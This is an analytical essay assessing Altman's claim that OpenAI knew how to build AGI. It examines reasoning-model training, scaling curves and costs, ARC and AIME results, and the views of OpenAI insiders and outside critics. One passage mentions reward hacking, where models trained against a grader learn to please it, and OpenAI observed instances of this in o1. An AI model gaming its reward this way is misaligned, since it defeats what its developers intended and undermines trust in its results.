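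The phrase indicates only that OpenAI has an established idea of AGI and that the claim is about that idea. The post's next paragraph treats superintelligence as a step beyond it. Altman may have conceded only that the claim does not cover superintelligence, or he may have had in mind a somewhat looser version of the old idea, like the one he described in February. A reading in which OpenAI had given up on AGI does not fit, because he described the company as getting closer to it in the same post.

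Of the two definitions that fit, the charter's is the better standard for judging Altman. If he wanted an easier one, he could have used the remote software engineer he had just described to Bloomberg. Instead, he referred people to OpenAI's past, where they would find the charter's definition, which was still on the company's website.

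## Did "know how to build" mean a complete recipe or a bet on further scaling?

Even when people agree on what AGI is, they can mean different things by saying they know how to build it. A firm that has built ten suspension bridges knows how to build an eleventh. An engineer with a sound design for a span longer than any in existence also knows how, in a weaker sense. Someone who expects steel cable to be strong enough to cross a certain strait by 2050, because it gets stronger every decade, might sound just as confident with much less justification.

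### Four strengths of "knowing how"

At its strongest, the claim means that OpenAI had a complete recipe, a list of steps that would produce AGI without any new scientific idea. The best proof would be a working AGI, and OpenAI had none to show. To support the claim without one, the company would need a tested method for every ability that AGI requires and a reason to think the methods work together.

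OpenAI might instead have had every method it needed, with only engineering left to do. Each method would already work on a small scale, but nobody would yet have combined them, run them at full scale or made the result reliable. OpenAI could support this claim with a working example of each required ability, even a weak one, and with similar systems that became reliable through ordinary engineering. But a problem that looks like engineering may turn out to need a discovery.

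If OpenAI had a research plan, it would expect to need discoveries and would know roughly which ones. Its evidence would be a list of the gaps, some reason to think the list is nearly complete, and a good record of closing similar gaps. The plan could fail if OpenAI couldn't close one of the gaps or had left one off the list.

Extrapolating from past scaling requires the least understanding. OpenAI would have measured its models' scores rising with computing power, and would expect them to keep rising until the models amount to AGI. It would not have to explain how the missing abilities will appear, but it would need a trend that has held over a long range, a score that tracks AGI, and enough money and chips to keep scaling.

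A company can hold more than one of these views at once. For instance, it might have a research plan that consists mainly of further scaling. In ordinary speech, people loosely say they "know how" to do something when they have a good plan, but rarely when they have only a trend line.

### The November 2024 interview

Altman came closest to explaining the claim two months before he made it. In *How To Build The Future*, a November 2024 interview with Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, Altman said it was the first time he had felt that "we actually know what to do". He added that getting from there to AGI would take "a huge amount of work", that there were "some known unknowns", and that it would take a while and be hard.

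He was answering a question about how OpenAI worked and why it was moving so fast. He said the research and infrastructure paths were "fairly clear" and the product path was getting clearer, so everyone could focus on the same goals. OpenAI had lacked that clarity for a long time. Earlier in the interview, he recalled its first working days in January 2016, when about ten people gathered in Greg Brockman's apartment and asked what they should do now. In that context, knowing "what to do" means knowing what to work on, which is a weaker claim than knowing how to build AGI.

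The "known unknowns" rule out a complete recipe, but they could be matters of engineering or of science. Altman's comments on OpenAI's five levels suggest that they were at least partly scientific, and that OpenAI had a research plan with a recognized gap. He had been telling people that models would move quickly from reasoners to agents, but that the step from agents to innovators would be much harder and would need "some medium sized or larger new ideas".

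Then he saw a demonstration that made him doubt the gap. At a Y Combinator hackathon for OpenAI's o1 model, Camfer, a startup that makes computer-aided design software, built a program that repeatedly improved the shape of an airfoil. The first shape could not fly, and the final one had a competitive amount of lift. Tan thought this sounded like level 4. Altman replied that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him "you can get a huge amount of innovation just by using these current models" creatively.

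If Altman was right, new ideas mattered less than he had thought, and OpenAI was closer to having all the ingredients. But the airfoil is weak evidence for that, because software can calculate an airfoil's lift, so a program can try a shape, check the result and try another. In the same interview, Altman described an innovator as something that explores a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period until it understands it. The airfoil example doesn't fit that description, since engineers understand airfoils very well and a hackathon lasts a day or two. Altman also said only that existing models could do more than he had assumed, not that the new ideas had become unnecessary.

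He also said, "We could hit some unexpected wall or we could be missing something," but added that OpenAI still saw a lot of progress ahead. The interview supports reading the claim as a research plan with recognized gaps, though he had begun to suspect that the largest gap was smaller than it looked.

Altman may have become more certain between November and January, since OpenAI announced o3 in that time. But he never said which unknowns he had in mind in November, so nobody outside the company can tell whether o3 resolved any of them. His wording in February suggests that little had changed. "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear," he wrote in *Three Observations*, almost the phrase he had used with Tan. In *Reflections* itself, he credited OpenAI's progress to "a steady stream of research miracles", which a complete recipe would not depend on.

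*Three Observations* also explains why Altman was so confident in the plan. He wrote that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", which is an extrapolation from past scaling. The January claim therefore most likely meant that OpenAI had a research plan with gaps, and that Altman expected further scaling to fill them.

OpenAI's own history shows that such a plan can be right about the direction and still take most of a decade to work out. Altman told Y Combinator that one of the company's first flip charts listed the goals of training a big unsupervised model, meaning one that learns from data nobody has labeled, and then solving reinforcement learning. That is a fair outline of how OpenAI made o1 some nine years later. Yet the founders did not know that the big model would be a language model, and they spent years on robots and on agents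 that played video games. Altman said they could have moved far faster if they had known at the start what they knew in 2024.

### The probable ingredients

Fast Company Middle East took the "next paradigm" in *Reflections* to mean o1 and o3, and nothing else OpenAI had released fits. OpenAI keeps the details of those models secret, but its researchers have described them in outline, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about R1, a comparable model. Four ingredients stand out in these descriptions.

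Pretraining comes first because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes gets right. A model that fails a problem on every attempt learns nothing from it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, made a similar point in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He doubted that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have gained much from learning to reason, and compared it to a pigeon that would not get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years.

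The next step is reinforcement learning on problems with known, checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the correct one. Suppose 8 chains out of 64 end correctly. An algorithm then makes the model more likely to write chains like those 8 and less likely to write chains like the other 56. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because this training only requires checking the final answers.

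Useful habits can appear in this way without anyone designing them. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman described reading the chains of thought of an early version of the model. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and go back to look for a better path. He had long waited to see a language model do this but had doubted that one would, since they only predict the next piece of text. The same model beat every system his team had built specifically for mathematics.

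The third ingredient is more test-time compute, which can go into a longer chain of thought or into many attempts at the same problem. OpenAI reported results for both on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school math students in the United States. GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, solved 12% on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function picked the best of 1,000.

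The last ingredient is tools. As Brown pointed out, a model can't work out a stranger's date of birth by thinking longer, but it might find it with a web search. A model that can run code can test its own program, and Camfer's hackathon entry worked because the language model could operate design software. Tools are also the main difference between an agent and a chatbot, so any plan for AGI that does economically valuable work has to include them.

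### Why checkable answers matter

Brown explained the appeal of o1's method with a Sudoku. A Sudoku is hard to solve, but a finished grid is easy to check, so a solver with enough time can keep trying until something fits. He contrasted this with naming the capital of Bhutan. Someone who does not know it gains nothing from two years of thought, because they cannot recognize the right answer. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking one the generator-verifier gap, and reasoning models gain most where this gap is wide.

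When answers are easy to check, the check can supply the reward during training and help the model choose among its attempts when answering. The second use can make a large difference. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the rule that allows 50 submissions per problem, and it scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, because it could make thousands of wrong attempts and the contest's grader would still pick out the programs that worked. A lawyer drafting a contract has no such grader to test thousands of versions and find one that would hold up in court.

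It is much less clear what happens without such a grader. The quality of a business plan may take years to show, and two good editors can disagree about an essay. Engineers can ask people or another model to grade the attempts, but a model trained that way may learn to please the grader rather than do the job well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward without doing what its makers wanted, and OpenAI saw "interesting instances" of it while testing o1.

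A comparison by OpenAI suggests that the gains were uneven. OpenAI asked human trainers to choose between answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1 it released, without telling them which was which. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some tasks that were mainly about language. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, later called it "highly uncertain" how well reasoning training carries over to fuzzier subjects. It also warned that suitable training problems might run short, even in mathematics and coding.

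Brown disagreed with at least the strong version of this doubt. He pointed to deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes long reports. He said the models do this extremely well even though no program can check whether such a report is good, and he took this as proof that they can succeed without an answer key. It does prove that the method is useful outside mathematics. But how much people like a product is a loose measure of its quality, and OpenAI released deep research after Altman made his claim. In January 2025, almost all the public evidence came from subjects where a computer could mark the work.

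### What o1's curves showed

OpenAI's evidence that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more thinking was two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one for each factor. The points in both lie close to a straight line, which encourages extrapolation.

The lines make the gains look better than they are, because the horizontal axes are logarithmic and each equal step to the right multiplies the computing power by the same factor. On an ordinary axis the curves would flatten quickly. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that such charts are rare in science, and that a researcher would expect brute force, simply trying again and again, to need exponentially more computing power for steady gains. That does not show that o1 was brute force, but a team that ran older models thousands of times per problem and kept the best answer got lines of a similar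 shape. OpenAI also left the numbers off the horizontal axes, so outsiders could not see how much computing power any of the gains took.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used the spacing of the axis marks to work out that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. A hundred times as much thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. But a model that thinks longer costs more every time someone uses it, while a company pays for training once.

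OpenAI later showed a similar training chart for o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. Ord reads the chart as showing that accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold, or between 15 and 16 points per tenfold increase. The nearly constant slope over that range gives real support for extrapolating the trend, but the evidence covers only one exam.

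### What o3's scores cost

The other striking result came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), language models improved from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. On 20 December, the organizers reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power.

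| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so the costs in the table are estimates, which the organizers later revised using the price of a related model. The figures published in December were different. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported a cost of $6,677 for running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles, about $17 each, but no figure for the expensive setting. The organizers had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

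The jump from 5% to 75.7% is impressive because ARC Prize judged that GPT-4 could not have made it with any amount of computing power. The step from 75.7% to 87.5% is better evidence about scaling. It took 172 times the computing power to gain 11.8 points, or a little over 5 points per tenfold increase. That is a third of the slope on o3's mathematics chart, partly because scores have less room to rise near the top.

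OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public practice puzzles. The organizers had not tested a version without that training, so they could not tell how much of the score came from the training. Fortune reported that OpenAI was letting only safety researchers apply to use the model, so most researchers could not check for themselves.

In January 2025, Altman could point to a method that had produced one large jump in performance and a curve that suggested further gains. The jump supports the view that OpenAI had found an important ingredient, though ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. Whether further gains would lead to AGI depends on how far the curve can be extended.

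### Extending the line

Suppose a model scores 40% on some test, AGI would score 90%, and the score rises 10 points each time the company uses ten times as much computing power. The model needs 50 more points, so the company has to multiply its computing power by ten five times over:

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If OpenAI's training compute grew at that rate from January 2025, it would reach about 78,000 times its starting level after seven years (5⁷) and 100,000 times in early 2032.

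The answer depends heavily on the slope and the growth rate. In the table, 15 points per tenfold increase is about the slope of o3's mathematics chart, and 5 is about its slope on the ARC puzzles. The slower growth rate, 2.5 times a year, is Epoch AI's figure for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter.

| Points gained per tenfold | Increase needed to go from 40% to 90% | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
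|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 2,200 times | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 100,000 times | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 10 billion times | 14.3 | 25.1 |

All of these figures assume that the line stays straight, and a percentage cannot rise in a straight line forever. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes an S-shaped curve, on which gains start slowly, speed up and then level off. Written out, the score R after an amount of computing power C is

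R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount that gets the model halfway between them, and B sets how steep the climb is. Take a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and B = 1. With a tenth of C_mid the score is 25.5%, with C_mid it is 50%, and with ten times C_mid it is 74.5%. Those three points lie on a perfectly straight line, and anyone who extended it would predict 99% at the next tenfold increase. The formula gives 79.4%. Nothing in the three points warns of the ceiling.

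Researchers still disagree about how soon such a ceiling matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only at a scale most training runs never reach, and a straight line fitted its data about as well as the S-curve. Its predictions for mathematics were highly reliable only up to about twice the computing power, and those for coding and planning varied more. Extrapolating to 100,000 times goes far beyond that range. None of this work existed in January 2025, though OpenAI may have had similar private measurements.

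The scaling trend driving progress had also just changed. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord dates the switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning to late 2024. Altman could fairly reply that the gains continued, which is what users care about. But if progress depends on finding a new trend whenever an old one stops producing gains, the forecast is partly a bet that researchers will keep finding them.

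The calculation also assumes that funding can keep up with rising costs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million at the start of the example would cost about $780 billion at the end, just over seven years later. Epoch AI put the whole industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and thought that the leading laboratories might soon hold so much of the world's computing power that they could not keep growing faster than the supply of chips.

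Reinforcement learning looked cheap at first only because companies had spent so little on it. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. That same month, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in a passage Epoch AI quotes that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and called it a unique moment. The o1 and o3 results came from that early stage, so they are a poor guide to the cost of later steps.

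Some limits have to do with time. Companies have been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, and the example takes nine years unless companies add chips faster to compensate. Time also limits test-time compute. If a model thinks for three weeks before it answers, as Brown told Latent Space, its makers need at least three weeks to find out whether a change improved it.

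Altman argued in *Three Observations* that investors have no reason to stop funding AI because each equal step in intelligence is worth far more to the economy than the one before. He also said that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If the value of each step grows faster than its cost, the spending pays for itself however large it gets. But he gave no figures for the value of a step, and OpenAI was losing money at the time.

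Better methods would also shorten the wait. Forethought cites an estimate that they cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Combined with fivefold growth, that brings the example down to a little over four years. But those savings come from researchers' ideas, so anyone who counts on them is no longer relying on scale alone.

Even if the scaling trend continues and the money lasts, the trend leads to AGI only if the score measures AGI. The o1 and o3 curves tracked accuracy on a mathematics exam. OpenAI cautioned that although o1 outscored scientists with doctorates on a science test, it was not more capable than they are "in all respects". Smooth curves are also easiest to obtain on problems like the ones in training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, for example, fits its curves to held-out problems of the same kind.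 Even with the higher level of computing power, o3 failed about 9% of the public set of ARC puzzles, including some that people find straightforward.

A scaling curve for AGI as the charter defines it would have to show, on its vertical axis, how much economically valuable work a system can do better than people while working with little supervision. OpenAI had published no such curve when Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI.

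## How did OpenAI's own researchers, past and present, see it?

OpenAI's researchers were in the best position to know the size of any gaps in its January 2025 research plan. Several current and former employees have spoken about what AGI still requires, though none was directly answering Altman's claim. Most spoke months later, after seeing results that he had not seen when he made it. They disagreed mainly about whether AGI needs another basic idea.

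### Nothing fundamental missing

The boldest remark came from Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI. On 4 January 2025, a day before Altman's post, he wrote on X that he "kinda" missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". This goes further than Altman's claim, which was about AGI. Windows Central quoted McAleer in its headline about Altman's claim but cut the quote off after "know how", which made his remark seem to be about AGI too.

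According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), McAleer's remark suggests that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to superintelligence. But he gave no method or reasons, and he may have been half joking. Windows Central also quoted a technical employee who said in December 2024, after the full release of o1, that OpenAI had "already achieved AGI". These posts show that some staff were excited, but they contain no evidence that outsiders could check.

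In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview given after the release of o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, argued that progress in AI rests on the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), large-scale pretraining, and reasoning. He also expected models to get better at handling images and other media. He predicted that people looking back from 2035 would find no fundamental idea beyond these.

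McGrew based this on what OpenAI's researchers could already see in 2020, when they had trained GPT-3 but not yet released it. He said the roadmap was "fairly obvious internally". They would do more pretraining to get to GPT-4, and add other media until a model could operate a computer. They were also starting to experiment with test-time compute. When Anthropic released a model that could use a computer, friends asked McGrew whether he had seen it coming. He had, because two people had worked on the idea together at OpenAI years before. One of them went to Anthropic and the other developed Operator, OpenAI's own computer-using agent. The idea had to wait until models were good enough with images.

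McGrew thought OpenAI had the main ideas, but that progress could still be slow because a great deal of difficult work remained. While training o1, OpenAI knew it wanted the model to use tools in the middle of a chain of thought, but it took six months to build and release a model that could. McGrew expected later improvements in reasoning to be harder and less obvious. Pretraining was already giving diminishing returns, and the next big step there would require a new data center, which takes years to build.

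Noam Brown remembers the roadmap as less obvious. He told Latent Space in June 2025 that there had been "a lot of debate" inside the company about what should supplement pretraining. Many researchers were interested in reinforcement learning because they were running short of data, and gave less thought to letting models think for longer. One colleague left for a competitor after OpenAI had discovered the new method but before it announced o1. This person didn't think the discovery was a big deal until their new colleagues reacted to o1 by changing their whole research agenda. If people inside OpenAI could underrate a breakthrough that had already happened, McGrew could easily be wrong that there are none to come.

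McGrew was also less definite about AGI than the interview's title. He was predicting which ideas would produce "more and more intelligence", and said the result might be AGI or "something different". If nobody had found another fundamental idea or built AGI by 2035, he would be right and Altman would probably be wrong. "I think I'm right. I kind of hope I'm wrong," he said, because being wrong would be more fun.

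Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, was more certain. On 1 April 2026 he told Big Technology that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go, and that the answer was AGI. He was defending OpenAI's decision to bet on text models, which the interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, had asked him to explain. OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, and some researchers think video and image models are the better route to AGI, because a model has to understand something about how objects interact to depict them.

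Brockman's main argument was that deep learning, the method behind all these models, is extremely general. He said a model learns the rules that produced its training data and can then apply them to new situations. OpenAI had found that almost any mathematically sound idea gives fairly good results with enough engineering and computing power. The GPT design could also handle speech and images, so OpenAI could choose it without giving those up. As evidence of the models' progress, he described a physicist who had been stuck on a problem for some time, gave it to OpenAI's model and had a solution 12 hours later.

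The argument from generality also supports video models, as Brockman more or less acknowledged. The physics result is impressive, but AGI has to be broad, and solving one hard problem is little evidence of breadth. Brockman also said that OpenAI did not have enough computing power to pursue both kinds of model. That is a good reason to choose one, but it doesn't show that the chosen one leads to AGI. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes" and said that in this field "you have to make a bet". He may have been certain that text models would reach AGI but less certain that they were the best way to get there.

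Brockman also had a fairly modest AGI in mind. He expected it within a couple of years and said it would still be "jagged", meaning far better than people at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. It would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, a description that leaves out physical work. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI was there yet, Brockman said he was "basically like 70, 80% there". He could have meant that OpenAI had gone most of the way or that he was mostly persuaded it had arrived. He also said that more "science and research" lay ahead, and that OpenAI was building an automated researcher to help produce new breakthroughs. Chiang, in *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, gives March 2028 as the company's target for a fully automated researcher.

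### Open problems and a new way to scale

On 17 January 2025, 12 days after Altman's claim, Brown complained on X about "vague AI hype". He saw good reasons for optimism but wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". He called o1 a new scaling paradigm that OpenAI was still early in scaling, and said the company had not yet achieved superintelligence. The Decoder took him to be contradicting McAleer, while Nolan thought he was trying to calm rumors of a secret breakthrough. Neither reported that he mentioned Altman's claim.

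Brown's post is incompatible with a complete recipe but fits a research plan well, and an interview he gave the month before suggests he thought OpenAI had a good plan. PodRocket's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* dates the interview to the day before o1's full release. According to a summary on TubeGraph, Brown recalled telling Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in late 2021 that AGI was more than a decade away. Models were getting smarter through pretraining but still struggled with tic-tac-toe, and nobody had a general way to make them use more computing power when answering.

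Sutskever agreed that pretraining would not be enough, but suspected the missing method might not be so hard to find. Brown had expected the search to take at least ten years, but OpenAI largely succeeded in two or three. By December 2024, Brown believed the remaining research questions would be no harder than the ones researchers had already answered.

Of these researchers, Brown offered the best support for Altman's confidence. He had been a skeptic, had named the obstacle in advance, and changed his mind when his colleagues overcame it. But he was still guessing how hard some unsolved problems would be. His last such guess was too pessimistic by a factor of about four, and this one could be too optimistic.

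In June 2025 Brown described one of the open problems to Latent Space by comparing language models with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from many human games, much as a language model learns from text. It also used computing power to think before each move, as reasoning models now do. Finally, it became far better than any person by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Language models had not reached that stage, and Brown said many people saw it as perhaps the last one needed for superintelligence.

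Brown was doubtful because Go is a two-player game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In games like that, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which is what a Go player wants. Mathematics has no opponent, so a model that sets itself problems and tries to solve them won't necessarily move towards interesting or useful mathematics. Brown expected "really weird behavior". Someone would have to work out what the model should aim for.

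Brown's career shows how scaling can work well and still leave something out. In *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course, he credits progress since 2019 mainly to more data and computing power, then asks whether scaling is all you need. He uses the example of computer poker, where research groups competed each year and came to focus on building the largest model. In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University tested its program against four top professionals over 80,000 hands. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets in each hand). The Decoder reports that his later work on another poker program, Libratus, showed that giving a program more time to calculate led to better moves. Scaling was the right approach in poker, but researchers had been scaling model size instead of calculation time.

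### Altman's denial of 20 January

Three days after Brown's post, Altman denied on X that OpenAI had built AGI. This is consistent with his earlier claim, which was only that OpenAI knew how to build it. But it contradicts the employee who thought OpenAI had achieved AGI in December, unless the two were using different definitions.

Altman's change of tone is harder to dismiss. He was now telling people to expect far less, two weeks after publishing a sentence that had helped raise their hopes. But he did not withdraw that sentence, and in the new post he also promised "some very cool stuff".

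### Learning after training

Three prominent people who had left OpenAI thought something more basic was missing. Jerry Tworek was the most specific. He joined in 2019, when the company had about 30 employees, and worked on the reasoning models from their beginnings to o3. He announced his departure on 5 January 2026, a year after Altman's claim, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026).

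In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Tworek says that when a model fails at something, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly". An employee who gets a task wrong can usually do it better within days, but a language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so its mistakes at work do not change them. The model can try again and read a record of what went wrong, but Tworek sees no good way for it to "update its beliefs and its internal knowledge based on failure". He would not call a system AGI until it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

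In January 2026 Tworek said AGI would require continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, and might arrive by 2029, according to The Decoder. He has since founded a company to work on continual learning. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company is looking for learning methods beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for designs that scale better than transformers. Tworek is therefore trying to improve on all three techniques McGrew named, although both men helped to produce OpenAI's reasoning models.

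Brockman gave something close to a reply in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Ben Thompson observed that agents had become much more useful once they could write things down, and asked whether that was enough or whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman said that what matters is whether the system learns from its user and adapts, and that whether memory has to be "baked into the weights" (the model's internal numbers) is one of the "details". Two years earlier, he said, people would have insisted that models needed to take in enormous amounts of text at once, but a simple scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far".

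Brockman is right that the mechanism doesn't matter if the behavior is the same. Tworek's standard, that models can get unstuck, is also about behavior. They disagree about whether notes are enough to produce that behavior. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferences or the reason last week's attempt failed, but it's less clear that they can give a model a new skill. A person can't learn to play the violin by reading good notes about it, and some office skills may be similar. Researchers could settle this by giving an agent and a new employee the same unfamiliar job and comparing how much each improves over several months.

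Sutskever thinks the weakness lies in how models learn. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and took part in the brief removal of Altman. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, about three weeks before the claim, he said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

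Sutskever told Patel that the models generalize much worse than people, and illustrated this with two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because that student's ability seems to extend beyond contests. He thinks today's models resemble the first student.

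Sutskever and McGrew disagree most sharply about whether training a model on one kind of work improves it at others. McGrew said that intelligence is "very generalizable", and that a model trained on mathematics also gets better at legal reasoning. If so, OpenAI can train on problems with checkable answers and expect improvement nearly everywhere. If Sutskever is right, it has to train for each kind of work separately, and the model will keep failing at the kinds nobody thought to include. Both can point to real examples, so the question is how much improvement carries over, and neither gave a figure.

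Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, because agents still lacked several abilities, including continual learning. He has since become more impressed with agents. According to CEO OS's *Skill Issue* (2026), a summary of a March interview, he said coding agents had crossed a threshold in December and he had not typed a line of code since. He had also built a program that ran experiments on its own and overnight found better training settings than he had found with two decades of experience. That is a real advance, but a computer could score every attempt, as with Camfer's airfoil.

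### How much their opinions are worth

These public remarks come from about eight people, mostly on podcasts and social media, and are not a representative sample of OpenAI's researchers. In public, employees could freely agree with the claim but had good reasons not to contradict their chief executive.

Nearly all of them also had something to gain. OpenAI's employees benefit if investors believe the company is close to AGI, and Brockman was explaining why it should spend heavily on one kind of model. McGrew no longer worked there, but he had led the work on reasoning, and it would be flattering for him to think that this breakthrough was the last one needed. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, and Tworek's is also new. Neither company would have much of a case if the largest companies could reach AGI just by spending more on methods they already had. But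 the two men's doubts may have come before their companies, since someone who sincerely thinks an idea is missing has a good reason to leave and look for it.

Researchers who left OpenAI did not necessarily disagree with Altman's claim. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* that Tworek left to do risky basic research, which he thought OpenAI no longer had room for when measures such as user growth came first. Steven Adler left for different reasons. Three weeks after the claim, Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Adler thought the race to AGI was a "very risky gamble" with humanity's future, which is a worry about what happens if the companies succeed.

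The most credible remarks are those that went against the speaker's own interests or leanings. Brown and Brockman worked for OpenAI and were optimistic about its methods, yet both said there was research left to do. Tworek was about to look for an alternative to those methods, but still thought AGI could arrive by 2029.

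## How did researchers outside OpenAI respond?

On the night Altman published his post, an MIT professor asked Gary Marcus how he could be so confident that OpenAI was not very close to AGI. Marcus answered with a thread on X, which he republished in his newsletter the next day. He listed eight problems, some of which he had been writing about for decades, and argued that nobody had a "principled" solution to any of them.

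He objected that nothing OpenAI had made public justified Altman's confidence. He wrote that he was not completely certain AGI was out of sight, and that he would look at new evidence if it came in. For most of the eight problems he gave a sentence and a link, so the strength of his reply depends on the work he linked to.

### Small changes to school mathematics

Marcus began with distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is given later, which can make the model fail. He described an early example in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to repeat numbers written in binary, using only even numbers for training. The networks could repeat some even numbers they had never seen, but they systematically failed on odd ones.

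Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the networks had never seen a 1 in the last place and had not learned to copy one. Such a network might turn 7 (0111) into 6 (0110), whereas a person would notice that the rule is to repeat the number. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling in between the examples they have seen but do badly when they have to go beyond them.

He believes that today's far larger models have the same weakness, and his main evidence was a study from Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on grade-school math word problems. They took 100 questions from a popular public test, turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. The resulting 5,000 questions take the same steps to solve as the originals. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and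 versions with an added sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

In one problem with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
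|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

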